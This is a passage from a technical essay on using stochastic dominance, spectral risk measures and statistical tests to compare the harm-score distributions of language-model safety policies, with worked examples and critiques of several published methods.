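With linear weights, B's improvements add up to a favourable gap of 1.48, and its worst response gives an unfavourable gap of 0.19 × 6 = 1.14. The difference is 0.34, which matches 4.24 − 3.90. Exponential weights with $\lambda = 3$ give the following results.

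| Policy | Weighted favourable gap | Weighted unfavourable gap | Reduction in risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| B | 1.41 | 1.64 | −0.23 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

A weighted unfavourable gap of zero means first-order dominance only if the weights are positive everywhere. Under the CVaR weights for the worst tenth, C has an unfavourable gap of zero because C is worse only among the mildest responses, where those weights are zero.

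### The claim of universal control

Chittepu and colleagues train a model under the constraint that its weighted favourable gap over the baseline is at least some required amount $\kappa$. They say that weighted dominance of this kind "universally controls" a broad class of spectral risk measures, so that improvements under it guarantee improvements in the corresponding measure. The identity shows how much of this is true. If $G_+^w \ge \kappa$, then

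$$\rho_w(C_0) - \rho_w(C) \ge \kappa - G_-^w.$$

The risk measure falls by the full $\kappa$ if the unfavourable gap is zero, and it still falls if the gap is smaller than $\kappa$. Otherwise, the constraint does not guarantee any improvement, and the risk may rise. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition in their formal result but not in their abstract.

The example shows why the condition matters. With the exponential weights and a required favourable gap of at least 1, A and C fail, with gaps of 0.83 and 0.90, although both dominate the baseline in second order and A also dominates it in first order. Only B passes, with a gap of 1.41, even though it is the only policy that raises the risk measure the weights define. The constraint also doesn't limit B's worst cost, which could rise from 15 to 150 without changing the favourable gap.

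Chittepu and colleagues reply that, in practice, the unfavourable gap tends to shrink towards zero as training converges. That may be so, but the constraint ignores this gap and so does not guarantee that it will shrink. An evaluator can check any particular model by calculating both gaps or, more simply, by comparing the two scores.

The word "universal" also overstates the result. Each spectral measure has a corresponding weighted constraint, but satisfying one does not ensure that the others hold. Under linear weights, for example, B improves by 0.34 even though its CVaR for the worst tenth rises by 6. By the agreement theorem, second-order dominance is the condition that ensures they all hold, and a large favourable gap under one set of weights does not imply it. First-order dominance, which the formal result requires for its full guarantee, is stronger still, and once it holds, the constraint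 adds only the size of the improvement on the chosen measure.

Limiting the unfavourable gap would come closer to controlling every spectral measure. If the unweighted unfavourable gap is at most $\varepsilon$ and a spectral measure's weights never exceed $M$, the weighted unfavourable gap is at most $M\varepsilon$, so the policy's value on that measure can exceed the baseline's by at most $M\varepsilon$. One limit therefore covers every measure with bounded weights, though the bound loosens as the weights concentrate on the tail. For the CVaR of the worst tenth, $M$ is 10, so B's unfavourable gap of 0.6 limits the rise to at most 6. The actual rise, from 9 to 15, equals this bound.

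### Agreement over a range of weightings

An evaluator may be unable to justify one exact set of weights, but requiring a policy to do at least as well as the baseline under every possible set is as strict as dominance. Light proposes a compromise called reference-weighted dominance. The evaluator states a reference weighting and a range around it, and a policy dominates the baseline if it does at least as well under every weighting in that range.

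Light's weights do not attach to quantiles. They attach to the separate comparisons that make up an ordering, which for first-order dominance are the chances of exceeding each cost level. Let $L_j$ be the policy's chance of exceeding level $j$ minus the baseline's, so that positive values are unfavourable. Each level has a reference weight $r_j$, and the reference weights add up to 1. The permitted weightings $\pi$ also add up to 1 and satisfy

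$$k\,r_j \le \pi_j \le K\,r_j, \qquad 0 \le k < 1 \le K,\ k<K.$$

The policy dominates if $\sum_j \pi_j L_j \le 0$ for all of them. Light's full definition allows the lower and upper limits to follow different reference weightings.

There are infinitely many permitted weightings, but only the least favourable one needs checking. It gives every level its minimum weight, which uses up a total of $k$, and then assigns the remaining $1-k$ to the levels where the policy does worst, up to the maximum for each. The second step is a tail average, so with a single reference weighting the whole test reduces to

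$$k \cdot \operatorname{mean}(L) + (1-k)\cdot \mathrm{CVaR}_s(L) \le 0, \qquad s = \frac{1-k}{K-k}.$$

This CVaR averages over the worst *cost levels* and not over the worst responses.

For B, take the fifteen levels from "above 0" to "above 14" with equal reference weights, and let each weight range from half to twice its reference value. Then $s$ is one third, or five levels. The average of $L$ is −0.04 over all the levels and 0.1 over the worst five, because B has a 10 percent chance of exceeding each level from 9 to 14 and the baseline has none. The test gives 0.5 × (−0.04) + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03, so B fails. If the weights may range only from 0.8 to 1.25 times their reference values, the result is −0.014 and B passes. With $K = 1/k$, B passes when the largest permitted multiple is at most twice the smallest. Almost dominance, which also limits how much marginal concern may vary, gave the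 same factor of 2.

Unlike almost dominance with a single factor, reference weights let an evaluator who regards costs of 1 and 2 as trivial put no weight on the levels "above 0" and "above 1" and equal weight on the rest. C then has no unfavourable comparison left, so it passes whatever the range. B's advantages and disadvantages exactly cancel under the new reference weights, so it fails as soon as the upper limit allows any extra weight on the severe levels. The judgement that mild harms are trivial decides the outcome here, but it is at least visible in the reference weights.

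Light applied the method to the two groups of online sellers for which exact dominance narrowly failed. The comparison used 23 events in which one or more measures of service were poor. The better group did worse on only one event, by 0.0009 in probability. It still dominated until the permitted range of weightings was wide enough to include one that placed about 98 percent of its mass on that event. Readers can judge whether anyone would hold such a view, which is more informative than knowing only that exact dominance failed.

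### Who should choose the weights

Acerbi finds no natural choice among the admissible weights and leaves the decision to each investor's attitude to risk. There is also little technical guidance. *Spectral risk measures and the choice of risk aversion function* (2007) examines weights based on two standard utility functions and finds that exponential utility gives well-behaved measures, while power utility can give measures with perverse properties. Even the exponential weights rest partly on analogy, because the parameter that describes how a person's attitude changes with the amount lost is reused to describe how the weight changes with the *rank* of a loss. Knowing how averse someone is to losing money therefore does not determine how steeply the weights should rise.

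Chittepu and colleagues suggest that practitioners choose weights to suit the deployment, with almost no tolerance for harmful output in medicine and more in a general assistant. It is sensible for the weights to depend on the setting. But the harm mostly falls on users and third parties, so a developer's own tolerance for risk is not a good reason to lower the weight on B's worst response from 0.27 to 0.19, which changes the verdict. People who represent those at risk, such as a regulator or a hospital that will use the system, have a better claim to choose the weights.

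They would need questions they can answer without knowing the formulas. One is how many attempts a determined user is likely to make, which sets the power weights. Another is how much extra harm in the worst tenth of responses would cancel out one unit less harm in the mildest tenth. Linear weights count harm in the worst tenth 19 times as much as harm in the mildest tenth, and exponential weights with $\lambda = 3$ count it about 15 times as much. But between the worst tenth and the next worst, the ratio is only 1.12 for linear weights and 1.35 for exponential weights. For anyone worried mainly about catastrophes, it is more useful to ask about the tradeoff between these two worst tenths.

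To make spectral measures comparable, Van Beesten gives each one a degree of risk aversion between 0 and 1, set so that the CVaR of the worst share $s$ has degree $1-s$. In the version of this scale related to the Gini coefficient, the linear measure has degree 1/3, so it is about as cautious as averaging the worst two thirds of outcomes. The Wang, exponential and power measures in the table correspond to the worst 62, 56 and 50 percent. By this standard, all four are much less cautious than the CVaR of the worst tenth.

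However, the scale has its own parameter, and changing it can reorder the measures. A version based only on the highest weight gives the Wang measure the maximum degree of 1, ahead of the exponential and power measures, because the Wang measure's weights have no upper limit. Van Beesten suggests setting the parameter according to how heavy the tail of losses is, so that part of the decision rests on evidence instead of taste. For language models, that evidence would have to come from the rarest and most harmful responses.

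Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing the results. A developer who already had the table of scores could present B as an improvement by reporting the linear measure, without misstating any number. Light's statistical guarantees also hold only if the evaluator fixes the reference weights and the range independently of the samples used to test the policy. If the parties cannot agree on weights in advance, they can report the CVaR for every share, which shows where B is worse than the baseline and lets readers apply their own weights.

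## When lower harm scores mean a safer policy

Concluding that a policy is safer because its harm scores dominate the baseline's requires assumptions about where the scores come from and what the evaluator compares them with. Each of these assumptions can fail even when dominance holds.

### Pooled costs and single prompts

Suppose that users send two prompts, a and b, equally often, and that each policy always gives the same response to the same prompt.

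| | Cost on prompt a | Cost on prompt b |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 1 |
| New policy | 1 | 4 |

Over both prompts together, the new policy's harm scores are 1 and 4 and the baseline's are 1 and 5, so the new policy dominates. But everyone who sends prompt b now gets a much more harmful response. The earlier example of adults and teenagers had the same structure. Although an evaluator may know nothing about a model's users, they always have a record of the prompts, so they can compare the policies prompt by prompt.

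Dominance on every prompt implies pooled dominance. Let $p_x$ be the probability of prompt $x$, and let $F_A(c \mid x)$ be the probability that policy A's cost on that prompt is at most $c$. If $F_A(c \mid x) \ge F_0(c \mid x)$ for every prompt and every cost level, then

$$F_A(c) = \sum_x p_x F_A(c \mid x) \ge \sum_x p_x F_0(c \mid x) = F_0(c).$$

The same argument works for second-order dominance, with expected excesses in place of probabilities. Light proves that if two comparisons satisfy dominance with some tolerance, any mixture of them satisfies it with the same tolerance. The converse fails because a policy can dominate overall without dominating on every prompt. In the table, the new policy dominates overall but not on prompt b.

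The proof works for any values of $p_x$, so a policy that dominates the baseline on every prompt also dominates it on any mix of prompts users send. Pooled dominance may hold only for the mix in the test. If prompt b makes up more than half of the traffic, the new policy is more likely than the baseline to have a harm score above 1, so it no longer dominates. If prompt b makes up more than four sevenths, the new policy's mean harm score is also higher.

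In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for very safe responses offsetting harmful ones in an average. For example, harm scores of −10 and 5 on two prompts average −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 although the second response is unsafe. They instead count every negative score as 0 before averaging. This gives $E[\max(C, 0)]$, the expected excess of the harm score $C$ over a threshold of 0, which is one of the quantities that second-order dominance compares. It equals 0 only if the policy never gives an unsafe response.

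They tested the remedy on a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit made it no safer, while training on the rectified costs reduced the number of unsafe responses. In their main comparison, a small open model trained under the average limit reached a mean cost of −6.92, far inside the limit, but the cost model still rated 23 percent of its responses unsafe. With rectified costs, it rated 9 percent unsafe. The same kind of cost model guided the training, so a separate judge provides better evidence. GPT-4, working partly from other prompts, also found an improvement but rated far more responses unsafe, 54 percent with the average limit and 31 percent with rectified costs.

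First-order dominance prevents only part of this compensation. An extremely safe response cannot make up for a harmful one, but harm can still move from one prompt to another, as in the table. The rectified average also lets a policy trade a larger violation on one prompt for smaller ones on others unless the penalty is unlimited, and Peng and colleagues cap the penalty in practice.

Requiring dominance on every prompt would be too strict for most purposes, because a slightly worse answer to one prompt would be enough to reject a policy. The test would also need many responses to each prompt, whereas Chittepu and colleagues sample two per prompt in training. A workable compromise is to compare the policies within groups of prompts, such as medical questions or questions from children. The proof applies to groups as well as to individual prompts.

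### The spacing of the scores

First-order dominance depends only on the order of the costs. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $g(C)$ exceeds $g(c)$ exactly when $C$ exceeds $c$, so applying $g$ to every cost does not change the probabilities being compared. An evaluator who decides that a cost of 9 should have been 90 does not need to repeat the test, as long as the change keeps the costs in the same order.

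Second-order dominance is less robust to rescaling. Policy C dominates the baseline in second order, but if we take the square root of every cost, C's mean is 1.56 and the baseline's is 1.40, so C no longer dominates. An increasing convex rescaling preserves the ranking, because a convex nondecreasing function of a convex function is convex. C's advantage therefore holds if the score understates how much worse grave harms are than mild ones, but may not hold if the score overstates it. CVaR, spectral risk measures and the two gaps also depend on the spacing between scores.

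In a learned score, the spacing reflects how often annotators agree. The usual model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that an annotator judges response $y$ to be more harmful than response $y'$ as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c(x,y) - c(x,y'))}}.$$

A difference of 1 between two harm scores means that annotators pick the higher-scoring response as more harmful 73 percent of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95 percent. The difference therefore measures agreement rather than severity. Nearly everyone may agree that a mild insult is worse than a polite reply, which puts their scores far apart. The same annotators may split evenly between two sets of instructions for a weapon, which makes the scores nearly equal, because few can tell which one would kill more people. Such distortions do not affect first-order dominance as long as the scores put responses in the right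 order, but they do affect any measure that averages the scores.

### The zero point on each prompt

The formula contains only differences between costs on the same prompt. If we add a constant to every cost on prompt b, the constant cancels and the cost model fits the comparisons as well as before. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons within prompts whether a response with a cost of 4 on prompt b is more harmful than one with a cost of 1 on prompt a.

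This ambiguity can determine whether a policy dominates. If we add 10 to both policies' harm scores on prompt b, the baseline's scores become 5 and 11 and the new policy's become 1 and 14. The new policy is now more likely than the baseline to score above 11, so it does not dominate. The difference in means is still 0.5, because both policies face the same prompts and we add the same constants to their scores.

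Dominance on every prompt is also unaffected by the constants, since a constant shifts both policies' costs on a prompt equally. If costs are bounded, pooled dominance holds for every choice of constants only when one policy dominates the other on every prompt. This is because suitable constants can move the costs on different prompts into ranges that do not overlap, as adding 10 did in the example. Each range then contains the costs from only one prompt, so pooled dominance requires dominance on that prompt.

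Safe and unsafe labels, which Dai and colleagues collected along with comparisons, remove most of this freedom. Peng and colleagues explain how. They assume that every prompt has some response with a cost of exactly 0, and they treat the label "unsafe" as a judgement that a response is more harmful than that one. The comparison formula then gives

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(x,y)}}.$$

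A cost of 1 means annotators are expected to label a response unsafe 73 percent of the time, and a cost of 11 means they almost always will. So if about three quarters of annotators label a response unsafe, raising its cost from 1 to 11 contradicts their labels.

The evaluator must still assume that borderline responses to different prompts are about equally harmful. If annotators are more lenient about medical advice than about jokes, a score of zero corresponds to a different level of harm for each. Labels also barely distinguish very harmful responses from each other, because the predicted share of unsafe labels is above 99.9 percent at harm scores of both 8 and 12. Only comparisons can separate responses in that range, and each comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

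It is unclear whether Chittepu and colleagues used labels. They describe training the cost model on comparisons alone, but also say they followed the procedure of Dai and colleagues, which includes labels. This matters because they pool costs across all prompts and count responses as safe or unsafe. Without labels, the constants would depend on how the cost model generalises from one prompt to another. The results might be sensible, but the training data would provide no check on them.

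### Which baseline the policy beats

Dominance guarantees that a policy is at least as likely as the baseline to respond safely, but the policy may still often be unsafe. In the experiments of Chittepu and colleagues, about 45 percent of the baseline's responses were unsafe, and a policy could dominate it while being unsafe just as often. Their trained policies did far better, but dominance did not require this. In the extreme case, a policy whose harm score is always 8 dominates one whose harm score is always 9.

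The baseline can be any distribution of harm scores, not just that of the model before safety training. The evaluator can use the scores of the model already in service or of the safest alternative on the market, or write down a distribution without using a model. For example, the evaluator could choose a distribution with 99 percent of harm scores at 2 and 1 percent at 5. A policy that dominates it never scores above 5 and scores above 2 at most 1 percent of the time, so the comparison becomes an absolute standard.

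Even a demanding baseline does not exclude useless policies. If a refusal gets the lowest possible cost, a policy that refuses every request dominates every other policy, including all four in the running example. Refusing can also do harm, for example when someone who has overdosed asks what to do. A cost model that checks responses for dangerous content may miss this harm.

Claims about safety should therefore come with a measure of helpfulness. Peng and colleagues report the change in average reward, as scored by a model trained to rate helpfulness. On their larger model, rectified training raised the share of safe responses from 44 to 96 percent and the average reward by 1.01. The method that limits the average harm score reached 91 percent safe responses but lowered the reward by 0.71. On the smaller model, a third method raised the reward by 2.90, more than either of the others, but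 left 46 percent of responses unsafe. These models could become safer without becoming less helpful, at least as the reward model measures helpfulness.

### Many responses from the same policy

People use a deployed model over and over, so the harm from many responses matters more than the harm from one. If the responses are independent, dominance carries over. Suppose A dominates the baseline, and take $n$ independent copies of the coupling in which A's cost $X_i$ is never above the baseline's cost $Y_i$. Then

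$$\sum_i X_i \le \sum_i Y_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_i X_i \le \max_i Y_i$$

in every case, so A dominates both in total cost and in the worst of $n$ responses.

However, the advantage can become unimportant over many responses. In the running example, 10 percent of A's responses have a harm score above 5, compared with 20 percent of the baseline's. The chance that at least one of ten responses scores above 5 is 65 percent for A and 89 percent for the baseline. For 100 responses, both chances are above 99.99 percent. A still produces half as many such responses on average, but its better ranking makes almost no difference to anyone who needs to avoid them entirely.

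Repetition also seems to help policy B. Its mean is lower, so over 1,000 independent responses its total harm score is lower than the baseline's with a probability above 99.9 percent. B still does not dominate, since its highest possible total is 15,000 and the baseline's is 9,000. Tarsney reports a general consensus that such long-run arguments fail as a defence of averages, partly because they require an infinitely long run, which nobody faces. A model with millions of users comes closer to it than any person does. But the argument also requires that mild improvements for many users can make up for a catastrophe for one, and that failures are independent.

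The second assumption is especially doubtful, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses a day. Under the baseline policy, each response has an independent 1 percent chance of a harm score of 10. Under a new policy, the chance is 0.9 percent, but all the failures happen on the same days, perhaps because a trick for getting past the safeguards spreads among users.

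The new policy dominates for any single response. But the baseline produces about ten harmful responses a day and almost never more than 50, while the new policy produces none on most days and 1,000 on about nine days in a thousand. The distribution of a single response's harm score doesn't show how failures cluster. An evaluator worried about mass failures can treat a whole day's responses as one outcome. Neither policy then dominates, because the new one is more likely to do no harm but also more likely to do harm on a large scale.

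Responses to the same prompt are linked in a similar way. Someone who keeps sending prompt b in the first example gets a response with a harm score of 4 every time, and pooled dominance does not protect them. Dominance on every prompt does protect such a user, because the result for $n$ independent draws then applies to each prompt separately.

### Several kinds of harm

An evaluator who scores privacy, medical and other harms separately can ask for joint dominance, which requires a coupling under which the policy is never worse than the baseline on any kind of harm. Joint dominance implies dominance on each kind of harm, but the converse is false. Suppose the baseline leaks private data in half of its responses and gives dangerous medical advice in the other half. A new policy does both in 40 percent of its responses and neither in the rest. The new policy dominates on each harm separately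 because it causes each one in 40 percent of responses instead of 50. But the baseline never does both at once, so someone who considers the combination catastrophic would keep the baseline.

Joint dominance is also easy to lose, because a slight disadvantage on one kind of harm is enough to defeat it. In Light's comparison of online sellers, a small part of one transit-time measure was enough. If each of the 14 harm categories that Dai and colleagues used had an independent 5 percent chance of a trivial reversal, at least one reversal would occur 51 percent of the time. A failure of joint dominance is therefore weak evidence against a policy until the evaluator knows how large the reversal is. Combining the categories into one score avoids this problem but requires fixing the tradeoffs between harms in advance. An advantage of joint dominance is that unhelpfulness can be one of the categories,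 so a policy that refuses everything no longer dominates.

### Background risk

A policy is never the only source of harm, so someone who cares about total harm compares $C_A + Z$ with $C_0 + Z$, where $Z$ is the harm from everything else. If $Z$ is independent of the policy's cost, adding it never destroys first-order dominance and can create it. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz prove that some independent $Z$ makes $C_A + Z$ first-order dominate $C_0 + Z$ if and only if A has the lower mean cost. If the means are equal and A has the lower variance, some independent $Z$ produces second-order dominance.

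To see why, let $f$ be the density of $Z$. The baseline's chance of exceeding a total $s$, minus A's chance, is

$$\int \big[P(C_0 > t) - P(C_A > t)\big]\, f(s - t)\,dt.$$

The bracket is A's advantage at cost level $t$. The density of the background harm weights this advantage, as a person's marginal concern for harm did in the analysis of almost dominance. If the density is nearly flat across the range of the policies' costs, every level gets nearly the same weight, and the policy with the lower mean has the advantage at every total. Tarsney proved that A dominates if the density varies by a factor of less than $G_+/G_-$, the favourable gap divided by the unfavourable gap, over every interval as long as the range of costs.

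For policy B, the ratio is 2 and the harm scores range over 15 units. Suppose that the background harm has a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of $e$ for every $\rho$ units away from the centre. The theorem guarantees that B dominates the baseline if $\rho$ is above $15/\ln 2$, or about 22, though direct calculation shows that about 14 is enough. The policy with one harmful response in a million has a ratio of about 5.6 million, so a $\rho$ of 0.62 is enough. A little background risk therefore establishes dominance in the case where requiring exact dominance seemed absurdly strict, while B needs background uncertainty larger than the harms themselves.

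Whether B dominates also depends on the shape of the background distribution. No amount of normally distributed noise makes B dominate, because the normal density falls by ever larger factors far from its centre, so B's worst response outweighs all its improvements at very high totals. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz add a small component with thicker tails to normal noise. For a bet that wins \$12 or loses \$10 with equal chances, they construct a background risk with a standard deviation of \$3,525 that makes taking the bet dominate declining it.

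Tarsney uses these results to defend dominance as a complete theory of rational choice. Anyone who cares about the total welfare in the universe must be very uncertain about how much there is, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty has thick tails. He considers an option with a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a probability $p$ of saving two lives. It does more good than harm on average if $p$ is above 0.25. With Laplace uncertainty whose 95 percent range covers 1,000 lives, the option dominates doing nothing once $p$ is above about 0.2523. If the option might save 2,000 lives instead of two, the threshold is 0.00025 for the average and about 0.003 for dominance, twelve times as high. Dominance therefore nearly matches the ranking by averages in ordinary cases, but leaves people freer to decline tiny chances of enormous gains.

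The obvious objection is that uncertainty about distant events that the choice cannot affect should not change what anyone ought to do. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, counts dependence on such uncertainty as a drawback of rejecting fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain is better than any certain, finite gain.

But treating distant events as irrelevant also causes a problem. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* explains it with an argument about a distant planet. In a small version of the argument, a safe option creates one happy life, and a risky option creates four with probability 0.4 and otherwise none. The planet will have no happy lives if the risky option would succeed, and otherwise one, two or three with equal probability. The probabilities of each total number of happy lives are then as follows.

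| Total happy lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Risky option | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The risky option dominates with the planet included, so if the planet is irrelevant, the risky option must also be better without it. The same construction works for any chance of success, however small, if the prize is large enough and the planet has enough possible populations. Accepting both dominance and the irrelevance of distant events therefore leads to fanaticism. Kosonen adds that the irrelevance principle, in its most general form, contradicts dominance when expected values are infinite. A version limited to independent events avoids the contradiction but still leads to fanaticism.

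Tarsney answers the objection with a story about Methuselah, the only being in the universe, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10 percent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then Methuselah learns that a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, typically in the thousands. The first option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, which was the reason to choose it, and the second now gives a better chance of reaching any total, including 100. The argument is persuasive for someone who cares only about the total.

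The theory does not completely avoid fanaticism, because with enough background uncertainty, dominance can still require a gamble on a very small probability. Tarsney estimates that uncertainty about the whole universe could lower the probability threshold to one in a billion or less, and accepts this consequence. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney recommends that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive adopt incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

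The argument from background risk has more serious weaknesses when it is used to compare the safety of policies. It requires a scale on which the policy's costs and all other harm can be added together, and scores based on annotators' agreement don't provide one. It also requires the other harm to be independent of the policy's failures, which is unlikely if a model fails most often during a crisis. Above all, with enough background risk, dominance ranks policies by their mean costs, so B would count as safer than the baseline despite its worst response. A regulator who wants to know how much harm a product does, and to whom, has no reason to add the rest of the world's harm to the costs of both policies.

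## Judging dominance from sampled responses

The running example lists every cost with its exact probability. An evaluator of a real model has only a sample of its responses, but dominance depends on every cost level, including levels that few sampled responses reach. Two sampled distributions can cross when the true ones do not, or can fail to cross when the true ones do.

### The burden of proof

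A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data would be unlikely were that hypothesis true. Most tests of dominance take dominance as the null hypothesis. *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance* (Barrett and Donald, 2003) developed such tests for every order of dominance. The first-order test finds the cost level at which the new policy's share of responses above that level exceeds the baseline's share by the most. With $n$ responses from each policy, it rejects dominance at the 5 percent level if this excess is larger than about $1.73/\sqrt{n}$.

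Suppose an evaluator applies the test to policy B, which has a cost of 15 in one response out of ten, while the baseline never exceeds 9. With 100 responses from each policy, the excess must be larger than 0.173, so the test rejects dominance only if at least 18 of B's responses have a cost of 15. About ten will, and the chance of 18 or more is 1 percent, so the evaluator will almost always fail to reject the hypothesis that B dominates. With 1,000 responses, the threshold drops to 0.055 and the test nearly always rejects dominance for B, but it would still fail to do so for a policy with a catastrophe in one response out of a hundred.

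Davidson and Duclos (2006), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, object that when dominance is the null hypothesis, neither test result is useful. Rejecting dominance leaves the two distributions unranked, and failing to reject it is no reason to accept it. They instead take *non*dominance as the null hypothesis, so that rejecting it leaves only dominance. This is also the better choice for safety, because a small sample then makes the new policy less likely to pass the test instead of more likely.

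Let $\hat p_0(c)$ and $\hat p_A(c)$ be the shares of sampled responses with a cost above $c$ for the baseline and for policy A. The simplest test of nondominance calculates

$$t(c) = \frac{\hat p_0(c) - \hat p_A(c)}{\sqrt{\hat p_0(c)(1-\hat p_0(c))/n + \hat p_A(c)(1-\hat p_A(c))/n}}$$

at every cost level and rejects nondominance if even the smallest value is above 1.645, the usual one-sided threshold. The test needs no correction for examining many levels. If dominance fails, A is more likely than the baseline to exceed some level, and A would have to pass at that level too, which happens at most about 5 percent of the time in large samples. In simulations by Davidson and Duclos, the test was overcautious with small samples. They used two distributions that touch at one point, where the test should wrongly find dominance 5 percent of the time. It did so in 0.5 percent of trials when the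 larger sample had 16 observations and in 4.4 percent when it had 4,096.

### Leaving out the extreme tail

No sample can pass this test over the whole range of a continuous score. If A's sample dominates the baseline's, the highest cost in the two samples belongs to a baseline response. Just below that cost, one baseline response exceeds the level and none of A's do, so

$$t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-1/n}},$$

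which is barely above 1 for any large sample. A larger sample does not help, because it has a highest cost too. Cost models produce continuous scores, so the problem applies to them.

Davidson and Duclos therefore test *restricted* dominance, meaning dominance over a range of outcomes that excludes the extremes. They treat the end of the range like a confidence limit, extending it as far as the data allow. For costs, the evaluator would report the highest level up to which the sample establishes dominance. Suppose a new policy is half as likely as the baseline to exceed any given severe level. With 10,000 responses from each policy, the test has about an even chance of passing at a level that the baseline exceeds 16 times in 10,000, so the range has to leave out rarer harms.

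The formula also requires too little evidence near the end of the range. A level passes if three baseline responses and none of A's exceed it, but if both policies were equally likely to exceed that level, all three would come from the baseline one time in eight. Five such responses with none from A are enough, since the chance is then one in 32.

Davidson and Duclos give an ethical reason for the restriction as well as a statistical one. Writing about incomes, they suggest that hardship below some very low income is so severe that only the number of people there matters, not their exact incomes. The corresponding view about harm is that all responses above some cost are equally bad. This is a strong assumption, as policy B illustrates. B is no more likely than the baseline to exceed each cost level up to 8, so it dominates over that range, but the comparison leaves out the levels from 9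 upwards, where B does not dominate. A report of restricted dominance should therefore state where the range ends and how many responses from each policy lie beyond it.

Policy A dominates the baseline, but the test will almost never confirm this, because both policies have a 20 percent chance of exceeding a cost of 4. At that cost, the test passes at most about 5 percent of the time, however large the sample is. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing the slightly weaker claim that A's chance of exceeding any given cost is at most a small margin higher than the baseline's.

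### Sample sizes

A confidence band shows how small that margin can be. For any distribution, the chance that the sampled cumulative curve differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ at any point is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives a 95 percent band that extends

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.36}{\sqrt n}$$

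on each side of the sampled curve.

The margin of error for comparing two policies is the sum of their individual margins. If 10,000 responses from each policy give identical curves, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the new policy is at most 2.7 percentage points more likely than the baseline to exceed any cost level. That may be good enough for mild harms. But if the baseline causes a harm in 1 percent of responses, the rate could almost quadruple under the new policy and still be within that margin.

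The band is particularly uninformative about tail averages. With 1,000 responses, it allows an extra 4.3 percent of responses to have the highest possible cost. These would make up 43 percent of the worst tenth, so the CVaR of the worst tenth could be far higher than in the sample. If the cost has no upper limit, the band gives no upper limit on CVaR.

For a single rare harm, a direct calculation is more precise. If the harm occurs at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5 percent when

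$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A sample without failures is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any failure rate up to about $3/n$.

| Responses | Width of the 95% band on each side | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 3 in 100,000 |
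| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

A model that gives a million responses a day could fail 300 times a day and still have a perfect record over 10,000 test responses. The policy that does harm once in a million responses would have a perfect record in 99 percent of such tests. To show that its failure rate is at most one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million responses without a failure.

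Showing that a new policy fails *less often* than the baseline is harder still, because the evaluator has to see the baseline fail a few times. If the baseline fails once in 10,000 responses, the evaluator needs about 50,000 baseline responses to see five failures, and about as many responses from the new policy with no failures.

The sample cannot show how severe harms much rarer than $3/n$ are, or which policy causes them more often. First-order and second-order dominance both depend on those harms, so a claim of full dominance always rests partly on other evidence or assumptions. An evaluator can search for prompts that provoke failures, but applying the results to ordinary use requires knowing how often users send such prompts. The evaluator can also fit a curve to the observed tail and extend it, which assumes that unseen failures resemble milder ones. That assumption is doubtful if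 the unseen failures have a different cause, such as a newly discovered way around the safeguards.

### Repeated prompts and shared prompts

These calculations assume that responses are independent. If a model always answers a given prompt in the same way, ten responses to each of 100 prompts contain no more information than one response to each. Observing no failures then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Most models' responses to the same prompt are partly correlated, so counting prompts is safer than counting responses.

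Giving both policies the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the baseline exceeds some cost level on 50 of 1,000 prompts and the new policy does so on 30. With separate sets of prompts, $t$ is about 2.3. If both policies answer the same prompts and the new policy's 30 prompts are all among the baseline's 50, the policies differ on only 20 prompts, always in the new policy's favour, and $t$ is about 4.5.

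The test has to allow for this pairing. In *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes*, Linton, Maasoumi and Whang (2003) developed a test that takes dominance as the null hypothesis and allows dependence between the distributions being compared. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance: Some Further Results* extends the test of nondominance to correlated samples and to higher orders of dominance.

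### Tests of almost dominance

An arbitrarily small change can destroy exact dominance, so no sample can distinguish a dominating pair of policies from every pair that narrowly fails. Almost dominance allows small violations, so samples can provide positive evidence for it. Baíllo and colleagues test for it with the bootstrap, which treats the sample as if it were the whole population. They draw 2,000 new samples from the original one, with replacement, and calculate the violation share in each. If 95 percent of the new samples have a share below, for example, 0.05, they conclude that the true share is below 0.05.

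One of their applications compares hourly wages in Spain. In a sample of 9,249 men and 6,100 women in their twenties who work full-time, men's wages almost dominate women's. The estimated violation share is about 0.0007, but the upper confidence limit is 0.047. Even with thousands of observations, the data may rule out only violation shares far larger than the estimate.

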